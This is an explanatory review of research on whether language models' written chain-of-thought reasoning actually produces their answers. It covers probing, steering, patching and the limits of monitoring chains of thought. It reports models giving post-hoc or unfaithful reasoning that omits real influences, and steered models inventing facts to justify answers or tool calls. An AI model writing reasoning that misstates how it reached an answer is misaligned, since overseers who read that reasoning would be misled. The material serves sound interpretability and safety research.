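# How to test whether a language model's written reasoning produces its answer

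## What it means for a written step to produce an answer

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer, usually a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language. Older models wrote one when the prompt asked for it; developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones before they answer. Writing out the steps improves accuracy on many problems. It also lets a user look for the line where a sum went wrong, and a safety team scan for signs that the model is cheating. Both checks assume that the steps helped produce the answer. Reading the text cannot establish whether they did, because that depends on the computation inside the model.

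Suppose someone buys 3 packs of 8 pens and gives 5 pens away. Asked how many are left, a model writes "3 x 8 = 24, 24 - 5 = 19" and answers 19. A person who wrote that would very likely have got the 19 from the 24. The model may have done the same, or it may have had 19 before it wrote anything and then produced working to match. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of synthetic arithmetic tasks, states formally that a consistent chain fits genuine stepwise reasoning and after-the-fact explanation equally well. The paper therefore also defines stepwise reasoning by intervention, that is, by what the model does when the written middle step is changed. The model reasons stepwise if its next step always follows correctly from the middle step, even when that middle step does not belong to the question. Given the pens question and a planted "3 x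 8 = 26", such a model goes on to 21.

### From one token to the next

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. To produce one new token, the model runs everything written so far through a stack of layers, and this single run is a forward pass. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the two main components: attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position. The numbers that the layers compute at each position are the model's activations. At the end of the pass the model outputs a token, the software appends it to the text, and the next pass starts on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

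$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's question, $S_k$ is the text after $k$ new tokens, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". Once the model has produced "24", that token enters every later pass just as the "3" and the "8" of the question do.

Levy and colleagues stress that nothing except the tokens persists between passes. Real systems cache earlier activations to save time, but the cache holds only what the model would recompute from the same tokens. They compare the model to a person at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word each time. Such a person would write down intermediate results, but might well also do several calculations between one word and the next without recording them.

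The words need not state everything the model computes, even though the model can rebuild all of it from the tokens. Activations at one position can hold information that the token there does not spell out, and attention lets later positions use it. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, wrote rhyming verse, it often represented candidate rhyme words for the next line at the line break, before it had written any of that line.

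A long enough series of dependent steps must pass through a model's written text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information flows from earlier layers to later ones, and can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token. They distinguish tasks where a model has to think out loud from tasks where it only tends to. The pens problem needs only two operations, so it probably belongs in the second group for any recent model. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku did two operations without written working when it completed the code fragment "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The internal features for 4 + 5 fed the later multiplication, and the model didn't write a 9 anywhere.

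### Two routes to 19

A model's answer can depend on the question directly or through the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) draws these routes as P → A and P → C → A, where P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer. An ordinary transformer leaves both routes open because the pass that produces the answer has access to both the question and the written reasoning. The 19 may therefore come partly from the written 24 and partly from a calculation from the question that the model never wrote out.

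Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tried to find out which route a model was taking. They held the instruction fixed and swapped the model's reasoning for a correct worked solution, or for a copy with random digits in place of the real ones. Then they held the reasoning fixed and altered the instruction, for instance by adding "I think the correct answer is" and a wrong number. Their accuracy figures for GPT-3.5, in per cent, on three kinds of arithmetic:

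| Task | Model's own text | Correct text supplied | Corrupted text | Own text, wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long addition | 78.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 22.8 |
| Multiplication | 45.4 | 63.8 | 0.0 | 41.2 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 74.2 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 74.6 |

On addition, the instruction made a large difference and the text made no significant one. On the word problems, which are longer versions of the pens problem, the text made a large difference and the instruction did not. On multiplication, both mattered. Corrupted text ruined the answers, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 48.8% even with a correct solution in place. The model may have reached 100% on the word problems only by copying, since a worked solution normally ends with the answer. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. Still, it relied on its text for one kind of problem and ignored it for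 another, which is a good reason not to ask whether models use their reasoning in general.

### Needing the text, using it, and describing the process

A model can arrive at the same line about pens in different ways. It may read the written 24, subtract 5 and get 19, in which case changing the 24 to 26 changes the answer to 21. Or it may already have 19 by the end of the question and write the working to fit, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. In that case, changing the 24 to 26 leaves the answer at 19.

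Less obviously, the model may use the written 24 without having got it by multiplying 3 by 8. Suppose the user has added "I make it 19." The model could add 5 to the suggested 19 to get 24, write "3 x 8 = 24" because that step belongs there, and then subtract 5. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards in this way from a suggested answer when it could not compute a cosine. The written step and the calculation can also differ when the model is not working towards a suggested answer. The same model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a memorised rule for the last digit, but when the researchers asked how, it described carrying the 1. It gave that explanation on request after answering, so the explanation was not a chain of thought, but a written step can misdescribe a calculation in the same way.

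These cases raise three separate questions. Would the model have failed without the text? Would different content in the text have led to a different answer? Does the text correctly describe how the model reached its answer?

Use without need is probably common on easy problems. A model that can do the pens sum in a single pass may still use the written 24. Need without use is possible if the model benefits from the extra passes and not from the words, in which case a row of dots would work too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens let models solve problems they had previously failed, particularly after dedicated training.

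Levy and colleagues give the Catalan numbers as an example of text that a process needs and uses but that does not explain the process. Each term in this sequence, which comes from counting problems, depends on all the earlier ones. A program that appends one term at a time produces 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs the earlier terms to compute 42 as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1, but the list contains neither these products nor the rule for forming them. The program could even store every term with 10 added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract the 10 whenever it reads them back. It would still need every term, although the stored values would mislead a reader.

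A model could also, in principle, multiply 3 by 8 and subtract 5 internally, then write out those same steps without using them to reach its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

"Faithful" is the usual word in this literature, and it has covered all three questions at one time or another. Barez and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their paper, reserve it for text that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, a standard the Catalan list fails. Jia, Benton and Easley split the idea up differently, into properties they call logically independent:

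- Text is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, or in symbols if $H(A \mid C)$ is low. "24 - 5 = 19" passes whatever the model did with it.
- It is complete if the question adds almost nothing about the answer once the text is known, so that $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- It is necessary if altering it alters the answer.

They therefore call text "necessary" if the model uses it, even if the model could have done without it.

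The difference matters when researchers validate a measure. Jia and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Other language models judged that Qwen's text acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%. One measure of necessity, which blocks the model from using the text when it answers and records how far its predictions shift, ranked the two models in the opposite order. Jia and colleagues concluded that this measure was unreliable on its own. It may be, but the reversed ranking may not show this. Acknowledging a hint is part of describing what influenced the answer, and Jia and colleagues themselves argue that a model can rely heavily on text that leaves the hint out.

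### Where the doubt came from

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) popularised the practice. Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, including a tennis-ball problem much like the one about pens, and the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K. The gain disappeared when the reasoning came after the answer or was replaced with dots, which is decent evidence that those models needed the words on those problems. Wei and colleagues also called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but said that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

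In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased multiple-choice prompts by reordering the options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the models wrote detailed reasons for their wrong answers without ever mentioning the ordering.

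This is strong evidence that the text left out a cause. It is weaker evidence that the models ignored their text, although people often cite it for that. The bias could have steered the reasoning towards B, and the model could then have based its answer on that reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested more directly whether models use their reasoning, by cutting it short and inserting mistakes.

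### Which test answers which question

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two main text-based tests. Cutting the reasoning short shows whether the model needs it, while inserting an error shows whether the text constrains what the model writes next. Barez and colleagues observe that activation patching, which intervenes inside the model, can reveal which steps influenced an answer but doesn't guarantee that the words match the computation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports, across five models and four datasets, that concepts with a causal role in the answer do not always appear in the written reasoning. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), most methods assess a model or a whole response. An overall result like this can hide one step that the answer depends on among several that have no effect.

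| Test | What the researcher does | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing before the text | Trains a small classifier to read the final answer from activations at the end of the question | Need, indirectly: is the answer already available? | Whether the model draws on that early answer |
| Forced answering | Cuts the reasoning at some point and makes the model answer at once | Need | Whether the model uses the full text when it has it |
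| Filler | Puts dots in place of the reasoning | Need: the words, or only the extra passes? | How the model uses real reasoning |
| Text edit | Replaces a step with a different one and lets the model continue | Use | How the model arrived at the original step |
| Resampling | Generates the rest many times from a chosen sentence and compares the answers | Use, sentence by sentence | Whether the sentence describes the computation |
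| Activation patching | Replaces activations in one run with those from another | Use: which internal states carry the answer? | Whether the words match those states |
| Attention masking | Blocks the answer's access to the question or to the text | Use: how much does each route carry? | How the model behaves with both routes open |
| Hint in the prompt | Suggests an answer and checks whether the text admits its influence | Description: does the text omit a cause? | Whether the hint acted through the text or around it |
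| Attribution graph | Maps the internal features behind one token, then suppresses some to check the map | Description: did the model do the calculation it wrote? | Most prompts: Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter |

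## Testing whether the answer can be read before the reasoning starts

If a model already has the answer, 19, by the end of the question about pens, its activations should carry some trace of it there, before it starts writing its reasoning. A probe might find a trace that the model never uses, so the better studies follow the probe with an intervention.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for early answers to yes/no questions. They used five chat models without special training in long reasoning: Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The questions came from four tasks:

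- Anachronisms: does a sentence contain something from the wrong era, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
- Social Chemistry: is an action acceptable, such as "keeping things clean"?
- Sports Understanding: is a sentence about sport plausible, such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up"?
- Logical Deduction: given some facts about the order of three books on a shelf, does a further statement about them hold?

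Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers shuffled which option, (A) or (B), meant yes, so that a preference for one letter could not be mistaken for an early answer.

### From two averages to a score

The probe requires little more than averaging:

1. Let the model reason about 500 questions, and sort them by the answer it finally gives, right or wrong.
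2. Record the residual stream activations at the colon, the last token before the reasoning.
3. At each layer, average the activations for the yes questions, average those for the no questions, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Record the activations at the colon for 500 new questions, and measure how closely they point in the direction of that difference.

In symbols, let $x_i^{(\ell)}$ be the activations at the colon for question $i$ at layer $\ell$, and let $D_c$ be the set of training questions that the model answered with $c$. Then

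$$\mu_c^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{i \in D_c} x_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad w^{(\ell)} = \mu_{\text{yes}}^{(\ell)} - \mu_{\text{no}}^{(\ell)}$$

and a new question $j$ gets the score

$$s_j^{(\ell)} = \cos\left(x_j^{(\ell)}, w^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A higher score therefore means a stronger lean towards yes.

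To judge the scores, Cox and colleagues used the AUC (area under the curve, which some papers write as AUROC). Pick at random one question that the model went on to answer yes and one that it went on to answer no. The AUC is the probability that the yes question has the higher score:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{yes}} > s_{\text{no}})$$

A probe that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. A probe can't raise its AUC by always guessing the more common answer, as it can with accuracy.

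| Task | Gemma 2 9B accuracy without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) | AUC, Gemma 2 9B | AUC, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Social Chemistry | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Sports Understanding | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical Deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 | 0.688 to 0.878 |

Reasoning barely changed Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on anachronisms, and the probe predicted the model's final answer almost perfectly from the colon before the reasoning. On logical deduction, reasoning raised accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, and the probe's AUC was 0.878. Cox and colleagues take this difference to mean that models work out the logic answers while they write.

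That is probably right for Gemma 2 9B, but the pattern is less consistent across models than across tasks. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning on the logic task (62.4% without, 62.2% with), yet its AUC of 0.688 on that task was the lowest of all twenty. An answer can be hard to predict because the model works it out later, or because the model is close to guessing and random token sampling determines the answer.

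On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers with an AUC of 0.988, even though the model got only 67.2% of the questions right after reasoning. The probe was therefore predicting the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, unless most of the misses were outputs that the researchers could not parse.

To check the models' behaviour, the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots. This changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly did not need the text. The clearest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports questions, where dots changed 52% of answers despite an AUC of 0.956. This suggests that a model can still need its reasoning even when its answer can be read before the reasoning starts.

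A model can still use its reasoning even if its answer can be read before the reasoning starts. On an anachronisms task, replacing Gemma 2 9B's reasoning with dots changed only 2% of its answers, but replacing it with a lightly edited version that pointed to the opposite answer changed 70%.

### What the wording of the question gives away

By the time the model processes the colon, its activations reflect the whole question. If sentences containing "iPhone" nearly always led to a yes, a probe could score well by detecting traces of that word, whether or not the model had reached an answer. The usual remedy is to train a second classifier on the prompt text alone and compare its score with the probe's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the text classifier and a constant guess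 of the most common answer.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B, a model that can run with or without written reasoning, followed a conversation among several people and decided whether to interject or keep quiet. A probe on the activations before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier that used only which words occurred in the conversation reached 0.631. The two figures are within each other's margin of error (0.034 and 0.053), so the probe's score doesn't establish that the model was already leaning toward a decision. After the reasoning, the AUC was 0.976.

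Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide at once, without reasoning. Probing that version at the end of the prompt gave 0.997, against 0.621 for the text classifier. Their method therefore does find an early decision in a model that has one, which is good evidence that their probes were not too weak to find one in the original model.

They took two further precautions. Many of the conversations where silence was right came from ordinary background chat, while those that called for speech came from specially written scenarios. A probe could have learned to tell the two sources apart, so the researchers compared cases within one kind of scenario. They also chose the best layer using only training data. Cox and colleagues instead report the score of whichever layer did best on the test questions, which slightly overstates the probe's performance.

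The result depends on the material. The figures above come from three-line contexts. On complete conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest signal before the reasoning started, beyond what the text classifier picked up, but it was still far weaker than the signal after the reasoning.

Cox and colleagues don't report a text-only score. Word counts would probably fall well short of 0.99 on most of their tasks, but without that score it is hard to know how much of the AUC comes from the model's own processing.

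A probe that predicts the answer much better than word counts do may still not have found a decision. The answer depends on the question, so a probe could predict it from the model's representation of the question alone. Gemma 2 9B may represent the iPhone as out of place in 1945 just from processing the sentence. Cox and colleagues found some support for this when they checked which vocabulary words their directions favoured. These tended to be general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels. They argue that an active concept can reasonably be called a "pre-committed answer" if an observer could infer the answer from it. That seems fair for questions this easy, where representing the sentence's meaning may already amount to having the answer, but it is a weaker claim than the phrase suggests.

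### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To find out whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. While the model wrote, they added a multiple of $w$ to its activations at the layer where the probe had worked best:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w \qquad \text{for every token } t \text{ after the prompt}$$

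A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. They raised the strength in steps of 2, up to 20.

Any large enough push can damage a model's reasoning, and a damaged model that guesses between two options will change about half its answers. The researchers therefore repeated the test with random directions, each the same length as $w$ and at right angles to it. The share of answers changed by these random pushes generally levelled off at around 50%. The probe direction changed more answers for every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes had less effect on them. Stronger pushes also produced more unparseable outputs, which ended most of the runs early.

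The reasoning that accompanied the changed answers is the most interesting part. Cox and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether each text contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. They had predicted two patterns:

- Confabulation: the model states something false that supports the new answer. One steered model, pushed towards yes on a sports question, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.
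- Non-entailment: the premises are true but the answer does not follow from them. A question stated that limes were the cheapest of three fruits and asked whether "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. The steered model repeated that limes were the cheapest and then chose "implausible".

The third pattern combined a false premise with a conclusion that did not follow. It was the most common, at least in a random sample of 200 texts. The researchers had these texts judged twice. In the first round, GPT-5-mini found the third pattern in 108 texts and classed 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 5, presumably by mistake, as sound. The labels from the two rounds matched 81.5% of the time. Much of the steered text was therefore incoherent, and incoherence became more frequent as the steering grew stronger.

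Cases like the limes bear most directly on whether the written reasoning produced the answer. The text stayed correct while the answer became wrong, so the push cannot have worked by changing what the text stated. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can reach its answer without using the text.

The push acted on every token after the prompt, including the ones where the model chose between (A) and (B), so it may have biased that final choice directly. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the model states its answer. The push also didn't change the activations at the colon, the early state from which they had built the probe. The experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can change the answer, but it leaves open whether the state before the reasoning normally does so.

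The same procedure did much worse on GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The AUC was considerably lower than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where it exceeded 0.9. Steering changed a negligible number of answers compared with random pushes, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write, but accept that their steering method may not suit such models.

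### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They gave each model a request and a list of tools, such as a weather lookup, and tried to predict whether it would call a tool or reply without one. Their probe was a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each activation and outputs a probability. Just before the first token of reasoning, it predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test questions. This early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

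They then computed a difference of means, as Cox and colleagues had done, and used it to push models towards calling a tool or away from it. They report that this flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. With reasoning switched on and the strongest push, the flip rates were:

| Model | Test set | Pushed away from calling (%) | Pushed towards calling (%) |
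|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

Each figure comes from 100 questions. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it flipped no decisions. This control is a useful addition to random directions because it shows that a meaningful direction has no effect here if its meaning is irrelevant.

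In one case the user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it could not play songs. When steered towards calling a tool, it wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume but that this must be what the user needed, and it set the volume to 100. On When2Call, steering towards a tool call flipped 62 of Qwen3-4B's decisions. Two language models judged these cases and agreed on how to classify 58 of them. In 53 of those, the steered model had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

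The steering results do not quite establish that the models decide first and make up reasons afterwards. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model both while it read the prompt and while it wrote, so they altered its state before the reasoning and everything that followed. Qwen3-4B also flipped its decision more often with reasoning on than off. When steered towards calling a tool on When2Call, it flipped 62% of the time with reasoning and 29% without. If the model had fully decided before it began to write, reasoning should not have made it so much easier to steer. Part of the effect probably came through the written reasoning, which the steering kept distorting as the model wrote.

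The high AUC also needs some caution because it has no text-only score for comparison, and the prompt often makes it obvious whether any tool fits the request.

### Arithmetic that is not there yet

The pens problem requires a calculation, and models seem to handle calculations differently. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models small chains of equations such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to set out the steps: restate the equations, write B = 5, substitute it, write A = 6. The models got nearly everything right.

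All the values are single digits, so the probe had to choose among ten options instead of two. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for every layer, token position and variable:

$$\hat{v} = \underset{d \in \{0, \dots, 9\}}{\arg\max} \; (W h + b)_d$$

Here $h$ is the activations at that layer and position, and the probe learns $W$ and $b$ from 10,000 problems. The researchers kept every sum in those problems, such as 1 + 2, out of the 2,000 test problems, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising sums. They counted a value as worked out once the probe at the best layer passed 90% accuracy.

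For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe at any position in the question predicted A correctly 17.9% of the time and B 50.5% of the time. During the reasoning, these rose to 97.4% and 100%. Before the reasoning, probe accuracy for A was no higher than 26% in any of the nine models. In five of them it was exactly 17.8%, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. When the question stated a value outright, such as B = 2 in an easier version, the probes read it with 100% accuracy before any reasoning.

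Kudo and colleagues backed this up with activation patching. They copied activations from one problem into the same place in another, kept the written steps fixed, and checked whether the final answer switched to that of the first problem. Copying activations from the later reasoning steps often switched the answer, while copying them from the question had little effect. They conclude that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the final answer depends on the text rather than on something the model worked out beforehand.

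Part of this result is unsurprising because the written steps repeat every equation and stayed in place during the patching, so the model could take whatever it needed from the text just before the answer. The result is good evidence about where the model gets its answer when the steps are available, but weaker evidence about what it had worked out before writing them.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Kudo and colleagues point out that a model can answer many of Cox's questions from general knowledge. Cox's probes also performed poorly on logical deduction, which the model has to work out. Whether a model answers before it reasons therefore seems to depend on the kind of question.

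### What a failed probe can miss

A probe's failure to find an answer does not prove that the answer is absent. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and asked it what Qwen3-8B would recommend to someone wondering whether to walk or drive to a car wash. As a check, Jo tried activations that included the first tokens of the recommendation. The question "What answer is this model going to give?" got the right reply in 2 of 16 cases, while "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" got it in 11 of 16 from the same activations.

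A failed probe also does not show that the model needs its written steps. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. At the end of the prompt, their probe picked the final answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% by chance. After writing out its reasoning, the model was right 98.7% of the time. They still decline to conclude that the reasoning was necessary, and Kudo and colleagues' results on equations support that caution. Qwen2.5-7B could solve 77.8% of those equations with no written steps. The model can do the sum in the same pass that produces the answer, which leaves no earlier result for a probe to find.

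Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, re-tested the claim about arithmetic with these problems in mind. The first experiment looked for a digit that appears in the question, which is simpler than a calculated value. Shalev Merin made ten copies of each of many word problems, changing only one digit between copies, and subtracted each group's average from its activations to remove what the copies shared. At the end of the prompt, a probe could then identify the digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models, and more often in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which uses one question at a time, missed most of this information. It identified the digit 12% to 27% of the time, and 52% at best after training on 45,000 questions.

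This also makes a successful probe harder to interpret. If the activations hold traces of the 2 and the 3, a probe for B can partly reconstruct 5 from them even if the model hasn't done the addition. This alone may explain Kudo's 50.5% for B. Shalev Merin repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-7B and got somewhat higher results, 64% for B and 32% for A, but could not confirm that the model had calculated the values.

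A probe may find a value at a position where the model doesn't use it, even when the model has certainly worked that value out. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that contains a given city, without naming the country. From layer 12 onwards, the country was readable at the last token of the prompt at least 92% of the time. Yet replacing all the activations at that token with those for a city in another country, at any layer up to the twentieth, did not change the answer. Doing the same at the city's name changed the answer in more than 80% of cases, so the model was using the country at that position.

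The main re-test therefore relied on replacing activations. It used pairs of problems with the same answer but different steps, for instance:

- A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, so B is 5 and A is 6
- A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 2, so B is 4 and A is 6

Suppose the model answers directly, and has worked out B by the end of the equation for B and carries it forward. Copying the activations after that equation from the first problem into the second should then make it compute 2 + 5 and answer 7, which is the answer to neither problem. Shalev Merin replaced the activations at all five positions between the equation for B and the token just before the answer, at every layer. The predicted answer appeared in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activations at the digit that differed, such as the 3 in the first problem, produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs, so the model can respond to this kind of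 change. It seems to go back to the digits when it answers.

That supports Kudo and colleagues, though not completely. When two problems have the same answer, the test cannot detect a finished answer that the model carries forward, because copying a 6 over a 6 changes nothing. When the answers differed, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases. Most of this effect came from the equals sign directly before the answer, so the model may have begun to form the answer one step early.

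These results all come from one model and one type of problem, with the written steps left out. Shalev Merin could not determine whether Qwen2.5-7B already holds B when it is about to write the steps, which is the situation Kudo and colleagues set out to explain.

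## Tracking when the answer settles during the reasoning

A probe at the end of the question gives a single reading, before the model has written anything. Researchers can also probe throughout the reasoning trace to find out when the answer settles and how much the model writes afterwards. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. Their multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

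### Three predictions at every point

At each point in a trace, Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the letter the model would finally choose, right or wrong. They did so in three ways:

- An attention probe uses the model's activations up to that point.
- Forced answering makes the model choose a letter there and then.
- A monitor, in this case Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gets only the question and the text so far.

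The attention probe exists because simpler probes fail here. A linear probe on one token's activations predicted R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux 31.9% of the time, barely above chance (about 28%). The attention probe averaged 88.0% across all positions. It learns which tokens to weigh most heavily and predicts from their weighted average. In its simplest form:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_s \exp(q \cdot h_s)}, \qquad P(\text{answer}) = \text{softmax}\left(W \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

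Here $h_t$ denotes the activations at token $t$ in one layer, and the probe learns $q$ and $W$. The researchers trained the probe on traces cut at random points so that it would work on unfinished traces.

They also trained a probe on random labels. It scored 28.2%, and they concluded from this that the real probe extracts an answer instead of working one out. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because any probe trained on random labels would score about that low on new questions, however powerful it was. Still, a probe this small probably can't solve history questions by itself.

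Forced answering needs no training. The researchers inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, then the opening of the answer, and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. The drawback is that models are rarely stopped so abruptly in normal use. In two smaller versions of R1, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers matched the final answer less often in the second half of the trace than in the first, while the probe showed no such drop. The most likely explanation is that the interruption distorted the answers.

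The monitor had instructions not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference. This keeps its own knowledge out of the prediction, but "N/A" can't match the final answer, so a more cautious monitor would make the text look less informative than it is.

### Measuring performative reasoning

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already strongly confident in its final answer but keeps writing without revealing it. Their measure compares how fast two predictions improve. They smoothed the accuracy curves, took the slope in each 5% stretch of the trace, and averaged:

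$$\text{performativity} = \left| \Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}} \right|$$

where $\Delta$ is the average slope. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% over a trace while the monitor's rises from 20% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, and the score is 0.6.

| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
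| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering did well from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the science questions, all three began near chance and improved together for R1, but GPT-OSS still scored 0.227, about half its score on recall. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where they were less accurate, which could have lowered the scores. But forced answering requires no trained probe, and it gives the same ordering.

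The score can be near zero even when the probe is more accurate than the monitor. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead from beginning to end, the slopes would match and the score would be zero, so the starting accuracies matter as much as the score.

One of the clearest examples is a question about the meaning of "New World Order". From the first step, the probe assigned over 90% confidence to the answer R1 eventually gave. That confidence did not change as R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

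Forced answering shows that R1 could answer without writing more, but it doesn't establish that R1 had already decided. The model may have produced the answer only when forced to, as Qwen2.5-7B could do with short equations. Even when the letter stays the same, further reasoning can change how strongly the model favours it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared immediate and reasoned answers in a forecasting model. The immediate answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of test questions, and reasoning improved performance by only 1.9 percentage points. But on two-thirds of the questions, reasoning concentrated probability on the leading candidate.

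An answer that settles early can also be wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) scored every answer option at five points in the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of the model's errors, the wrong option had become the highest-scoring one by the midpoint and remained so to the end.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe could generally predict the final answer earlier in larger models. For the full R1, it was accurate almost from the start. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. However, the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave largely similar results.

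### Changes of course and early stopping

If a model writes "Wait, that's not right" when its answer has long been settled, the phrase misleads the reader. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. These responses contained 0.020 such events per step, against 0.045 in the others. The difference was similar for GPT-OSS, at 0.053 against 0.096.

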